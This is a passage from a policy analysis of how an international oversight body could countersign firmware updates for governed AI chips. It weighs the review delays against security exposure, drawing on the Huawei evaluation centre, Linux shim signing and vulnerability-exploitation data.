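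| Branches separately, plus three other packages | 15 | 450 | 195 |
| Branches together, plus three other packages | 7 | 210 | 91 |

These totals don't include time spent waiting in the queue. If releases for all three branches arrive on the same day and one team reviews them in turn, it signs them on days 30, 60 and 90, and the next quarter's releases arrive a day or so later. Data centres on the last branch would always be running firmware almost a quarter out of date, and the team would have no spare time for an emergency patch. Three teams working in parallel would use the same 360 review-days but cut every wait to 30 days.

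A joint review needs only one team to achieve the same 30-day wait, so it looks much better, provided the branches share enough code. The May flaw affected all three branches, which suggests they share a good deal. Reviewers would still have to check each branch's version of the fix, because Nvidia has to adapt it to code of different ages. Even with joint reviews, a release would be waiting for signatures on 120 days of the year, about a third of the time.

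The calendar also leaves out new branches. The first release of a production branch may contain months of new features, which would make it much more work to review than a quarterly patch. New feature branches would add at least four releases a year, bringing the total to 16 releases and 480 days of separate reviews. An oversight body could refuse to sign new feature branches because Nvidia intends them for early adopters, but this would mainly affect the companies training the largest models, which an agreement on AI chips is mostly about. Those companies are quite likely to be early adopters, since Nvidia sometimes ships these drivers with new versions of CUDA, its programming toolkit for GPUs.

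## Which flaws are urgent, and what does a delay in signing cost?

The harm from a 30-day wait for signatures depends on what the release fixes. Attackers never exploit most flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026), who works for the exploitation-tracking company VulnCheck, found that the number of flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number published in those months. For ordinary computers, an oversight body could rush patches for the few exploited flaws and take longer over the rest. For governed chips, it also has to consider who benefits from a flaw, because sometimes that will be the chip's owner.

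### Flaws the owner wants fixed, and flaws the owner might keep

Security advice usually assumes that a machine's owner wants to protect it. This is true when a flaw lets an outsider steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The weights may be the owner's most valuable asset, so the owner will want the fix immediately and resent any delay for review.

Other flaws let the owner escape the agreed rules. Suppose a bug makes a governed chip undercount its calculations, so that a training run over the limit appears to be under it. The bug doesn't harm the owner, and an owner who wants a bigger training run may prefer to keep it. Even if the oversight body signed the fix within an hour, the owner could decline to install it.

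A single flaw can let outsiders attack the chips and let their owner evade the agreement's controls. The owner could then patch the chips that outsiders can reach and leave the old firmware on a cluster in an isolated building.

Severity scores are a poor guide to flaws that a chip's owner could exploit. A flaw scores higher if a stranger can use it remotely and lower if the attacker first needs administrator rights. That makes sense when the administrator is the victim, but the owner of a governed chip already has those rights. Physical isolation likewise protects against outsiders, not the owner. In a post on Nvidia's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, someone who looks after GPU servers for a financial-sector customer asks whether patching is mandatory on a network with no outside connection, since the flaw needs local access. The question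 is reasonable for a company worried about intruders, but if an inspector is worried about the company itself, an isolated site with full local access is where cheating would be easiest.

### Why one flawed release can last forever

Anti-rollback protection blocks only firmware older than the minimum version stored in that chip. Petrie (2024) points out in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* that any release with a valid signature and a high enough version number will therefore load. This means anyone with a chip last updated before a flawed release can exploit that release indefinitely.

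Suppose release 6 has a bug that disables the limit on calculations, and release 7 fixes the bug and raises the stored minimum to 7. A chip that has installed release 7 will refuse release 6, but a chip still on release 5 will accept either, so its owner can install release 6 at any time, even years later.

A second signature doesn't help here, because the oversight body also signed release 6 before anyone knew about the bug. The chip can't detect that the signers no longer approve the release. Nvidia's H100 supports key revocation, according to a product brief that Petrie quotes, but a chip presumably has to receive the revocation for it to take effect. An owner who is avoiding updates would avoid that one too. Expiry dates like those in Aarne and Petrie's design would help more, unless the bug had also disabled the expiry check.

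Petrie's main remedy is remote attestation, in which a chip signs a report about its state with a key unique to that chip. The report would include the stored minimum version, so a regulator could see which chips can still load release 6. To get owners to install the fix, he suggests requiring it by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future chip purchases.

If a flaw hurts the chip's owner, the signing delay ends when the fix is available and owners rush to install it. But when a flaw helps the owner, signing the fix only allows enforcement to begin, because the oversight body can't demand proof that chips are running a release it hasn't approved.

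A fix that arrives ten days late leaves chips exposed for ten extra days. But if reviewers rush an emergency patch and miss a new hole in it, that hole can remain exploitable on every chip that hasn't yet moved past the patch, for as long as the chip works. For this reason, Petrie wants chipmakers to test each release thoroughly.

### Flaws that attackers have used

The clearest case in server firmware is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC that let attackers bypass the login and scored 10 out of 10 for severity. MegaRAC runs on baseboard management controllers, and server makers including HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo shipped affected products. SecurityWeek reported that attackers could install malware, alter the firmware or even damage the motherboard. The operating system could do little to stop them because this firmware runs outside its control.

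Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) dates the disclosure to 11 March 2025, and AMI released patches the same month. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June, 106 days after disclosure. Eclypsium, the company that found the flaw, says in *A Historic First* that it was the first in a management controller to enter the catalogue. A 30-day review starting on the day of disclosure would have finished eleven weeks before the listing, but the listing date only shows when CISA had evidence of attacks, which may have started earlier. SecurityWeek knew of no public description of the attacks.

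Attackers have probably also exploited flaws in phone GPUs. Qualcomm's *June 2025 Security Bulletin* (2025) says that three flaws in its Adreno graphics "may be under limited, targeted exploitation", citing Google's threat analysts. Qualcomm learned of two of them on 24 January and the third on 10 March, and sent patches to phone makers in May. ThaiCERT's *Google Fixes Two Actively Exploited Qualcomm Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that Google's Android update for August included two of the fixes. So the patches took two to four months to reach phone makers, and two of them took about three more to reach Android's monthly update, with no international body involved. Qualcomm rated the two January flaws critical, so low priority can't easily explain the wait.

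AMD's case involves the signature check itself. AMD's processors are supposed to accept updates to their microcode, a layer of low-level instructions, only if AMD has signed them. Google researchers found that they could get AMD's Zen processors to accept microcode of their own. TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* describes one of the resulting flaws, CVE-2024-56161, as a threat to confidential virtual machines, which are supposed to keep a cloud customer's data secret even from whoever runs the server. The attacker needs administrator rights, and the flaw scored 7.2 for severity. Because the adversary in this case is the person with administrator rights, it is the closest existing parallel to an owner escaping the rules on a governed chip.

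Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024 and AMD fixed it on 17 December, 83 days later. The two companies disclosed it in early February 2025. Google called the long timeline a one-off exception to its disclosure policy, because so many suppliers had to act in sequence. The researchers had built working malicious microcode, but TechTarget did not report any attacks that used it.

According to *EntrySign* (2026), from the Linux distribution Ubuntu, an operating-system update can't fully fix the broken signature check. Server owners need a new BIOS, the start-up firmware, from the machine's manufacturer. Without it, their processors can't verify AMD's new signature format and so can't load newer microcode. On older Linux versions, trying to load it may even return the processor to the microcode in the old BIOS. AMD's fallback is a final release that works with the old BIOS, from October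 2025. In April 2026, more than 18 months after Google's report, Ubuntu had finished its part of the fix only for its newest version.

A similar flaw on a governed chip would defeat countersigning altogether, so few fixes would be more urgent. The fix would also change which signatures the chips accept, so any chip that missed it might be unable to install later patches.

There seems to be no public record of attackers exploiting a flaw in the drivers or firmware of data-centre GPUs. When Nvidia fixed a batch of flaws in October 2025 that also affected its Tesla data-centre cards, heise noted that nobody had reported attacks. Attackers do target the software that runs on top of the drivers and firmware. Garrity counts 28 newly exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, in software such as tools for building models and agents. The lack of reported attacks on the chips is weak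 evidence that they are safe, particularly for flaws that help the owner, because a company that used one to get around a limit would have no reason to report itself.

### How soon attacks start

Two widely quoted measurements of attackers' speed seem to contradict each other. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier figures from the same series of 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024. Garrity, however, finds a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025.

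| Measurement | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean days from patch to exploitation (Kutscher) | −1 (2024) | −7 (2025) |
| Median days from publication to evidence of exploitation (Garrity) | 120 (2025) | 80 (first half of 2026) |
| Share of exploited flaws used on or before publication (Garrity) | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% (first half of 2026) |

One figure is a mean and the other a median, and they start counting at different events. The samples probably also differ a lot. A third of Garrity's 495 exploited flaws were in content management systems, largely WordPress plugins, while Kutscher discusses the Mandiant figure in connection with spies who target routers and other network equipment. We can't learn much about accelerator firmware from either sample. If states are the likely attackers, Mandiant's figure is perhaps the better guide.

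Both measurements cover only flaws that attackers eventually used. Within that group, waiting a month is risky. About 116 of Garrity's 495 flaws were already under attack by the day of publication, and around 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of it. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed high- or critical-severity flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

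It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. When Verizon announced its 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, it claimed that AI is shrinking the time defenders have "from months to mere hours" (quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*). But Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the report's data predate the surge in AI-assisted research on flaws. Kutscher doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and blames most successful intrusions on ordinary human and organisational failures.

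Garrity found that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI help, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication also stayed about level with 2024 and 2025, even though the number published grew by 45% in half a year. So AI has added many known flaws, but up to mid-2026 attackers hadn't made correspondingly more use of them. Garrity thinks people have overhyped AI's role so far, but that this may change as models with strong hacking skills become widely available. An oversight body setting procedures for the 2030s therefore shouldn't rely heavily on a count from 2026.

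### Official deadlines

Regulators are setting deadlines for fixing flaws without waiting for clearer data. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells US federal agencies how fast to fix flaws. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the public internet, whether attackers can fully automate the attack, whether they can take control of the system, and whether there is evidence of real attacks. If a flaw meets all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether attackers have already broken in.

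NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives 16 July 2025 as the deadline for agencies to deal with the AMI flaw, 21 days after CISA listed it. (SecurityWeek gives the 17th.) Under the new rules, agencies would probably have had only three days for a server with that controller exposed to the internet.

Most flaws won't get the shortest deadline, which is three days. CISA found that 1% of the flaws at one large agency fell into that group, and that 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue of exploited flaws, still expects three-day deadlines to be frequent, and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. CISA's directive gives agencies 180 days to comply, until 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, made matching rules mandatory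 from the same date. The directive doesn't bind private companies, though CISA encourages them to follow it. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA connected the new deadlines to AI.

A 30-day review can't fit into three days, and even a two-day review would leave the owner only one day to install the patch. Under the directive's predecessor, according to the NIST entry, agencies had to apply the vendor's mitigations when a product had no fix, or stop using the product if there were no mitigations. If a similar rule applied to governed chips, a government cluster might have to shut down while the oversight body read the patch, so a slow signature would also mean lost computing time.

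The four criteria also suit flaws that hurt the owner much better than those that help the owner. A bug that lets an owner remove a training limit needn't involve the public internet, and evidence of its use would be scarce because the owner exploiting it would have to report it. Such a bug could fail at least two of the four tests and get a long deadline. An oversight body would need its own test, perhaps based on how many chips the bug could affect and how quickly, since Petrie also worries most about attacks that are cheap to repeat across thousands of chips.

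### How long installation takes

Nobody seems to have published how long large GPU clusters take to install a security update. The best general figures are Verizon's, from about 13,000 organisations. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38%. The median number of catalogue flaws an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16.

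GPU clusters might do better than this, because their owners tend to have skilled staff, or worse, because updates interrupt work. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice to sites that share GPUs for research, asked administrators to install Nvidia's May fixes "as soon as operationally feasible" and warned that some updates might require restarting GPU jobs or rebooting machines. A big training run uses thousands of chips, so its operator can't easily update them a few at a time and would presumably prefer to wait for a convenient pause.

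The forum post about the isolated network lists 55 GPUs in 11 servers, including A100 and H100 models, running five different driver versions. Nvidia released fixes for three driver branches in May, but one of the site's versions, 575.57.08, belongs to a different branch, so the server running it would probably have to switch branches. Staff have to carry every update in offline and put it through change control. This is one anonymous account of a site that is tiny by frontier AI standards, but anyone who runs chips in a sealed facility for security reasons would face the same steps.

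### Adding up the exposure

For a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, a simple sum gives the average exposure window. If the chipmaker needs W days to write the fix, the oversight body needs R days to review it, and the owner then installs it over I days, then

mean exposure per chip = W + R + I/2

The last term is half of I because the owner is assumed to update chips at a steady rate, so the average chip waits half the period for the fix.

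If a fix takes 5 days to write and is then installed at a steady rate over 20 days, the average chip is exposed for 5 + 10 = 15 days with no review. A 2-day review raises that to 17 days, and a 30-day review raises it to 45. These inputs are invented, so it's worth redoing the calculation with measured or mandated times.

| Inputs | No review | 2-day review | 30-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: 5 days to write, 20 to install | 15 | 17 | 45 |
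| Verizon's median as the installation period: 5 to write, 43 to install | 26.5 | 28.5 | 56.5 |
| AMD's 83 days to write, 43 to install | 104.5 | 106.5 | 134.5 |
| CISA's shortest deadline: 5 to write, 3 to install | 6.5 | 8.5 | 36.5 |

A 30-day review adds 30 days in every row, which triples the exposure in the first row but lengthens it by less than a third in the AMD row, where the chipmaker and owners were already slow. Review would matter more in an emergency than the AMD row suggests, because an emergency patch would presumably go out faster. AMD was fixing a flaw that nobody was known to be exploiting, and it was coordinating with many server makers. The last row is the most worrying, because its owners install the patch within three days and a 30-day review makes their exposure more than five times as long.

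The sum probably makes slow owners look faster than they are. It assumes that every chip eventually gets the fix, but the organisations in Verizon's data left most of the catalogue's flaws at least partly unfixed. It also assumes that owners install the fix at a steady rate. If an operator waits for a training run to end and then updates everything on day 20, the average chip waits the full 20 days and the illustration's figures become 25, 27 and 55 days. Verizon's 43 days may not be quite the right input either, because it measures how long the typical flaw takes to patch fully across an organisation, and the organisations may not update at a steady rate.

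Attackers who started before the chipmaker noticed add days at the front. No review procedure can do anything about those.

The formula's last term, half the installation period, doesn't work for flaws that help the owner, because the owner may never install the fix. In that case, the exposure lasts until an inspection, an expiry date or some other pressure ends it.

### When nobody else knows about the flaw

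If the chipmaker finds a flaw itself and keeps it secret, nobody is exploiting it, and a month of review may cost nothing. Each day of review does carry some chance that someone else will find the same flaw, which is called rediscovery. Suppose the chance is roughly the same every day, at a rate r. If the flaw stays secret for H days before release, made up of writing time plus review time, then the expected number of days on which an attacker has it is

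H − (1 − e^(−rH))/r

For small r, this is close to rH²/2, so doubling the secret period H roughly quadruples the harm. Harm grows faster than the length of the review because a longer review gives attackers more days to find the flaw and gives an early finder more time to use it.

Once the fix is out, the safe assumption is that attackers compare the old firmware with the new and work out the flaw at once. The installation period then counts in full, at 10 days per chip in the illustration. Adding this to the expected days before release, with the same 5 days of writing, gives:

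| Daily chance of rediscovery | No review | 2-day review | 30-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 10.2 | 15.5 |
| 5% | 10.6 | 11.1 | 28.5 |
| Attackers already have it | 15 | 17 | 45 |

If attackers have a 0.1% chance of discovering the flaw each day, a 30-day review adds about half a day of exposure for the average chip, so the oversight body has little reason to rush. At 5% a day, the review adds about 18 days, more than half the exposure there would be if attackers had known about the flaw from the start.

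Nobody seems to have measured the rate for chip firmware. Garrity's low exploitation rates suggest that it is small for ordinary software, but a flaw in governed chips would be unusually valuable to a state that wanted to get around an agreement, and states can pay people to look for one. AI tools could raise the rate for everybody. The AI developer Anthropic said its Claude model had produced 23,019 findings in Project Glasswing, an effort to find software flaws with AI. By the time Garrity wrote, only 126 had become published flaws. If other groups run comparable models over the same code, they will presumably find some of the same flaws. Garrity could confirm attacks using only one of the 126, so there is little sign of this yet, though his data wouldn't include a state that had found a flaw and kept it secret.

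The danger of each day's delay could also jump in the middle of a review if the flaw leaks. An Asus update page, for example, mentioned AMD's microcode flaw about two weeks before the planned disclosure. If attackers get hold of a flaw on day 12 of a 30-day review, the remaining 18 days are as dangerous as they would be for any exploited flaw, so the signers would need some way to notice and speed up the review.

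## What can an outside reviewer check, and how long does it take?

A real review could take an hour or several years rather than the 30 days assumed so far, depending mostly on what the signers want to promise. An oversight body could mean any of these four things by signing:

| What the signature promises | What the reviewer needs | Time per release, once the arrangements are in place |
|---|---|---|
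| Every customer gets the same file | The file and a public list of fingerprints | Hours at most |
| The chipmaker built the file from the source code it showed the reviewers | The source code, the build tools and instructions for using them | Hours |
| The code that enforces the rules is unchanged, or changed only as described | All of that, plus the previous release and a reason for each change | Days to weeks |
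| The update contains no hidden weakness | All of that, plus skilled people to search the code | No natural end |

The times are rough guesses based mainly on the work of a British centre that reviews Huawei's telecoms equipment and a group of volunteers who review a small Linux program before Microsoft signs it. Each promise depends on the ones above it. For example, reviewers who find no problems in the source code have learned little about the patch if the chipmaker built the shipped file from different code.

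### The same file for everyone

A government could order a chipmaker to send one foreign customer special firmware, perhaps with a backdoor. Today the customer would have little chance of noticing, because the firmware would carry a valid signature. If the chips also require a countersignature, the special version won't run unless the oversight body signs it. The body can sign one file per release for each chip model and publish the fingerprint of everything it signs, so owners can check whether the file they received matches a published fingerprint. Reviewers can do their part without seeing source code or judging what the file does.

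A single file can still affect customers differently. Firmware can usually read the chip's serial number, so it could include an instruction that takes effect only on chips sold to a particular country. Reviewers would have to read the code to rule that out.

### Matching a file to its source code

Engineers write firmware as source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the machine code that the chip runs. Reading machine code is slow and needs special tools, so reviewers would much rather read the source. But they need evidence that the chipmaker built the shipped file from that source. They can get it from a reproducible build, which works like this:

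1. The chipmaker hands over the source code for the exact release, a list of the build tools with their version numbers, and a script that runs them.
2. The reviewer installs exactly those tools on a clean machine that the chipmaker doesn't control.
3. The reviewer runs the script and gets a second copy of the firmware.
4. The reviewer strips the chipmaker's signature from the shipped file, because nobody can recreate a signature without the signing key.
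5. The reviewer computes the fingerprints of both files. If they match, the files are identical.

If the fingerprints differ, the reviewer can't tell why from the fingerprints alone, because changing one character in a file changes its whole fingerprint. The reviewer has to compare the files piece by piece and find the cause of every difference. Many causes are harmless, such as a build date recorded in the file or a slightly newer compiler. But a reviewer who accepts unexplained differences could also accept a backdoor.

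A match doesn't rule out tampering, because a chipmaker and reviewer who use the same tampered compiler will get the same tampered file. Reviewers can reduce this risk by rebuilding the compiler themselves, which adds to the work before the first release.

### Eight builds in eight years

Britain has tried outside review with a company it didn't fully trust. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the staff held high-level British security clearances. They examined the source code of Huawei's telecoms equipment and reported their findings to the network operators and to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency. From 2014, an Oversight Board chaired by the head of the NCSC supervised the work and published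 a report each year.

The centre first tried to match shipped files to source code in 2011. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020), this was impossible because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the code. In December 2016, Huawei agreed to supply all the code and the build environments. It had redelivered the code by December 2017, and the centre noticed that every new package contained more code than the old one. Huawei's engineers then examined four products from different parts of the company and found that they couldn't build any of them twice and get the same result.

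After a lot of work on both sides, the engineers rebuilt one of the four, a piece of broadband equipment, from source. In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board expected Huawei to finish the rest of its British products by mid-2020. By 2019, no British operator had been able to install the rebuilt product, because it depended on software versions that their networks didn't have. The centre hadn't finished checking the other three.

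The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) blamed Huawei's build process. Huawei's build virtual machines still held leftovers from earlier builds. Many tools were long out of support, and some compilers produced different output from the same input. Components with the same version number contained different code. The centre and the NCSC concluded that Huawei would do better to redesign the process from scratch than to keep forcing individual products to match.

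By the end of 2019, the centre had verified eight builds, but each was still a special project rather than a product of Huawei's normal release process. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), eight builds also met the standard in 2020, though it is unclear whether they were the same eight. Huawei had promised that all official releases of its network products in Britain would meet it from December 2020. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they did. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* describes how the government shelved the next report while the centre went on working.

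Huawei was probably a hard case. The NCSC didn't think Chinese state interference had caused the defects, and a chipmaker with a tidier build process might make its builds reproducible in months. Still, an oversight body couldn't wait until an emergency patch arrives to start this work. Unless the chipmaker can already reproduce its builds, the reviewers will have to sign without knowing where the file came from.

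### How many people a full review takes

Besides matching files, the centre finished 39 evaluations of Huawei products in 2018, and it had 38 staff at the end of that year. Each evaluation therefore took roughly a year of one person's work, or somewhat less, since the staff had other duties. Finishing one in 30 calendar days would take ten or eleven people working on nothing else. If Nvidia released updates for three driver branches on the same day, reviewing them separately in that time would take more than 30 people. A patch should take less effort than a whole product, but only if the reviewers already know the product well.

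An oversight body couldn't hire those people quickly. Recruits to the Huawei centre typically waited six months for clearance, and some were refused it. An international body would have the harder job of finding reviewers whom several rival states trust.

Reviewers also depend on the company they are reviewing to deliver hardware and software on time. In 2019, Huawei was late with 5 of the 30 pieces of hardware and 3 of the 27 pieces of software that the centre requested, and one of these delays held up a planned review. In 2020, it was late with 6 of 9 hardware requests, though the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that this didn't affect the centre's work.

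Trade restrictions also delayed some of the centre's purchases of security tools. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019, and the listing covered the centre because it belonged to Huawei's British business. In November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company that wasn't on the list. A body that reviewed AI chips for several states would face the same kind of pressure from whichever state supplied its equipment.

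### Checking what a patch changes

In 2019, the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband access equipment, in code that ordinary users could reach. Huawei made an emergency fix within the agreed time, but its engineers also added a command that switched off the product's extra layers of protection. The HCSEC Oversight Board blamed Huawei's poor processes for fixing flaws, not sabotage. On a governed chip, a command like that could switch off the limit on calculations.

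Reviewers compare the old source code with the new and ask for a reason for each changed line. This is manageable if the chipmaker changes 20 lines and explains them, but much harder if the patch also includes several months of other work. Huawei's patches often altered a large part of the product, and its four British customers were running five versions of its 5G base station. The British centre reviewing Huawei's code had to analyse each version separately, and it couldn't use reviews done abroad because nobody could show that other countries used the same code.

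The review is easiest if the chipmaker keeps the rule-enforcing code in a separate file, because the reviewer can then check in minutes that the file's fingerprint hasn't changed. But unchanged code can still stop working when the code around it changes. For example, a new power-saving feature might silently stop sending data to the code that counts calculations. The reviewer therefore needs to check everything the rule-enforcing code relies on, which could be a lot on a modern accelerator.

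### Firmware that outsiders can't read

All of this assumes that reviewers can see the source code. Most accelerator firmware is proprietary, and Petrie and Aarne expect auditors to find it harder to verify than firmware on a chip designed for auditing. Without the source, reviewers can confirm that everyone has the same file, compare the machine code with the previous release, and test how the chip behaves. But ordinary tests won't reveal a backdoor that waits for a secret signal.

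Outside reviewers could read a chipmaker's source code in a secure building, as vetted people do with Huawei's code in Banbury. Huawei's own security teams approved that building to hold all of its source code. Nvidia or AMD might accept a similar arrangement for reviewers from friendly governments. They would have far more reason to refuse reviewers from China, and Washington might well forbid their access. China would have little reason to rely on a review that only Americans and their allies had carried out.

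Petrie and Aarne would prefer that reviewers rely less on proprietary code. Their guarantee processor would run open-source firmware that anyone could inspect for backdoors. In their most robust design, it checks the accelerator's data directly, so nobody has to trust the accelerator's internal workings. If that works, the chipmaker could fix a flaw in the accelerator's own firmware without a countersignature, and the oversight body would review only the much smaller guarantee processor code. Countersigning would then delay an emergency fix only if the flaw was in that smaller code. So far, this hardware hasn't gone beyond the early prototype. Changing the firmware on existing chips instead would leave the rules inside proprietary code.

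### The queue for shim

The closest thing to countersigning in everyday use is on ordinary PCs. Many PCs start only software with a signature they recognise, and PC makers generally install Microsoft's certificate, so Linux distributors need Microsoft to sign a small program called shim. According to Red Hat's *UEFI Secure Boot*, each copy of shim contains the distributor's own certificate and uses it to check the next program in the chain. Microsoft therefore has to sign each new shim, but not every Linux update.

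Volunteers from several Linux distributions review each shim before Microsoft signs it. Applicants follow the steps in shim-review's *shim review*: they copy a template, answer its questions, add the file they want Microsoft to sign and its build logs, and open a public request. The questions include why they can't reuse another distributor's shim, which patches they have applied and why, and how they protect their keys. Applicants then wait for a reviewer to add the label "accepted".

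The *reviewer guidelines* of shim-review set out the volunteers' checks. A reviewer rebuilds the file and compares fingerprints, and sends the applicant back to fix the build if they don't match. An application fails outright if it uses anything but the official shim source code. Reviewers also confirm the identity of new applicants by emailing them encrypted random words, which the applicants have to post in public, and consider whether the applicant is likely to be around to fix security problems in later years. The slow part is checking any patches a distributor has written for the program that shim starts, which the guidelines warn can be very time-consuming to do properly and may need extra reviewers.

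Even when the code is open, a build can be hard to reproduce. An applicant might specify an operating system version but not an exact compiler, so a later compiler update changes the result. Shims for Arm processors also had known problems, which reviewers tolerated until newer versions of shim and its build tools fixed them.

The guidelines and the template set no deadlines, and average waiting times don't seem to be public. Individual cases suggest that weeks are normal and months are possible. In *Please resolve the seemingly stalled secure boot shim issue*, maxamillion complained to the CentOS project that little or nothing was happening on the shim for CentOS Stream 10, so people couldn't install it with Secure Boot on. The project closed the complaint about a month later, but only because it merged it with another, which suggests that the delay wasn't over. Urgent fixes go through the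 same process. Shim 15.8 fixed seven flaws, one rated 9.8 out of 10, but distributors still had to get their own builds reviewed and signed.

Applicants cause some of the delay themselves. On 22 May 2026, five weeks before an old Microsoft certificate expired, Steve (2026), one of the reviewers, wrote that the team had expected a rush of applications that hadn't come. He urged distributors to get a new shim signed immediately, even if they weren't ready to release it. The process was still causing problems for distributors and reviewers in October, when Nagy (2026), in *Secure Boot*, planned a conference talk about them.

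Shim is tiny compared with an accelerator's firmware and its source code is public, so it should be quicker to review. But its reviewers are volunteers, and a treaty body could pay people to be on call. A few weeks seems plausible for a careful review of a small, well-explained change, but a review could take longer.

A careful review doesn't make a file permanently safe. *Many old shim versions are still accepted by secure boot*, an article from the news site LWN reposted by LinuxBot, reports that a US security centre found many shims with exploitable flaws that had never been added to the list of files PCs should refuse. An attacker with administrator rights can load one of them and bypass Secure Boot. Old countersigned firmware poses the same problem on governed chips, as the previous section explained.

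### Searching for hidden weaknesses

Reviewers can't honestly promise that an update contains no backdoor, which is what states would most like the signature to mean. In 2018, after eight years of work, the Huawei centre still reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. In 2019, it reported significantly more. Some previously reported flaws reappeared in newer versions. The HCSEC Oversight Board offered only "limited assurance" about the equipment and warned that matching a file to its source doesn't show that the source is secure.

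A well-made backdoor also looks like a mistake. A security expert told IT World Canada that nobody can say for certain whether someone put a vulnerability into code on purpose, and he doubted that any professional could vouch for so much firmware. So reviewers who find a flaw in an emergency patch may not be able to tell the other states whether the chipmaker was careless or hostile.

What reviewers can promise is that they searched for a certain time and found nothing. Suppose an update does contain a hidden weakness, and the reviewers have the same chance of finding it on each day they look. The chance that they miss it is then:

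| Daily chance of finding it | After 2 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 74% | 40% |
| 5% | 90% | 21% | 1% |

The daily chances of finding a hidden weakness are invented, because nobody seems to have measured them for firmware. In both rows, a two-day search misses most hidden weaknesses, so a body that signs in two days is promising something narrower than a patch without any. Whether a 30-day review is worth the extra exposure depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. If they have a 1% chance of finding a given weakness each day, they still miss about three quarters of hidden weaknesses after 30 days.

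### Do AI tools shorten the review?

There don't seem to be any published trials that time firmware reviewers with and without AI tools that look for flaws in code, so it is unclear whether these tools could cut a month's review to a few days. They were finding flaws in large numbers by 2026, but the available figures measure how many flaws they find, not how much time they save. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, only about one finding in 180 had become a published flaw by mid-2026, though some of the rest may be real flaws that companies fixed quietly or hadn't yet fixed. Somebody has to check each finding, so a tool that produces hundreds of them for one patch could make an honest review longer.

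The Huawei centre had a similar experience with its own automated tools, which it improved every year. The NCSC thought the tools had made the centre's analysis deeper and the centre more productive. The centre then found many more issues and changed its procedures so that staff would spend less time on unimportant ones. The NCSC attributed the increase partly to the centre's growing effectiveness but also to some especially bad code, so the effect of the tools alone isn't clear.

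AI would probably help most with comparison work, such as listing what a patch changes, tracing which parts of the firmware the change affects, or explaining why two builds differ. It might also catch incomplete applications before a human looks at them, which would save the shim reviewers some work. It can't do much about late deliveries from the chipmaker, six-month security clearances, or a state that wants to discuss the patch internally before it signs.

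Attackers can use the same tools, and they may use them during the review to find the flaw that the patch is meant to fix. The formula for rediscovery from the previous section gives some idea of who gains. Leave out the time it takes to write the patch, and suppose that AI makes both attackers and reviewers five times faster:

| Situation | Length of review | Daily chance of rediscovery | Expected days that attackers have the flaw before release |
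|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tools | 30 days | 1% | 4.1 |
| AI tools, and the review becomes five times shorter | 6 days | 5% | 0.8 |
| AI tools, but the review stays the same length | 30 days | 5% | 14.5 |

If the review speeds up as much as the attackers do, the exposure falls to a fifth. But if the reviewers work faster and the body still takes 30 days to sign because of meetings and paperwork, the exposure more than triples. So AI makes it more important to shorten the steps other than code review.

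A chipmaker or government that wants to plant a backdoor could also run the tools on its own code before submitting it, and keep rewriting the backdoor until the tools find nothing. So a clean result from a tool that anyone can buy is weak evidence that neither has planted one. Reviewers can use tools that the chipmaker doesn't have, as the Huawei centre did when it built its own, and ask for the source code, which outside attackers usually lack.

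The reviewers would also have to keep that source code secret. The Huawei centre's staff could do their core work only inside their secure building, and the reviews fell behind in 2020 when the pandemic kept many staff at home. An oversight body probably couldn't send a chipmaker's code to an AI company's servers, so it would have to run a model on its own machines. A state that doesn't trust an American chipmaker has little reason to trust an American model to check the company's code, so each state might insist on using its own model.

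## What can be agreed in advance to speed up urgent fixes?

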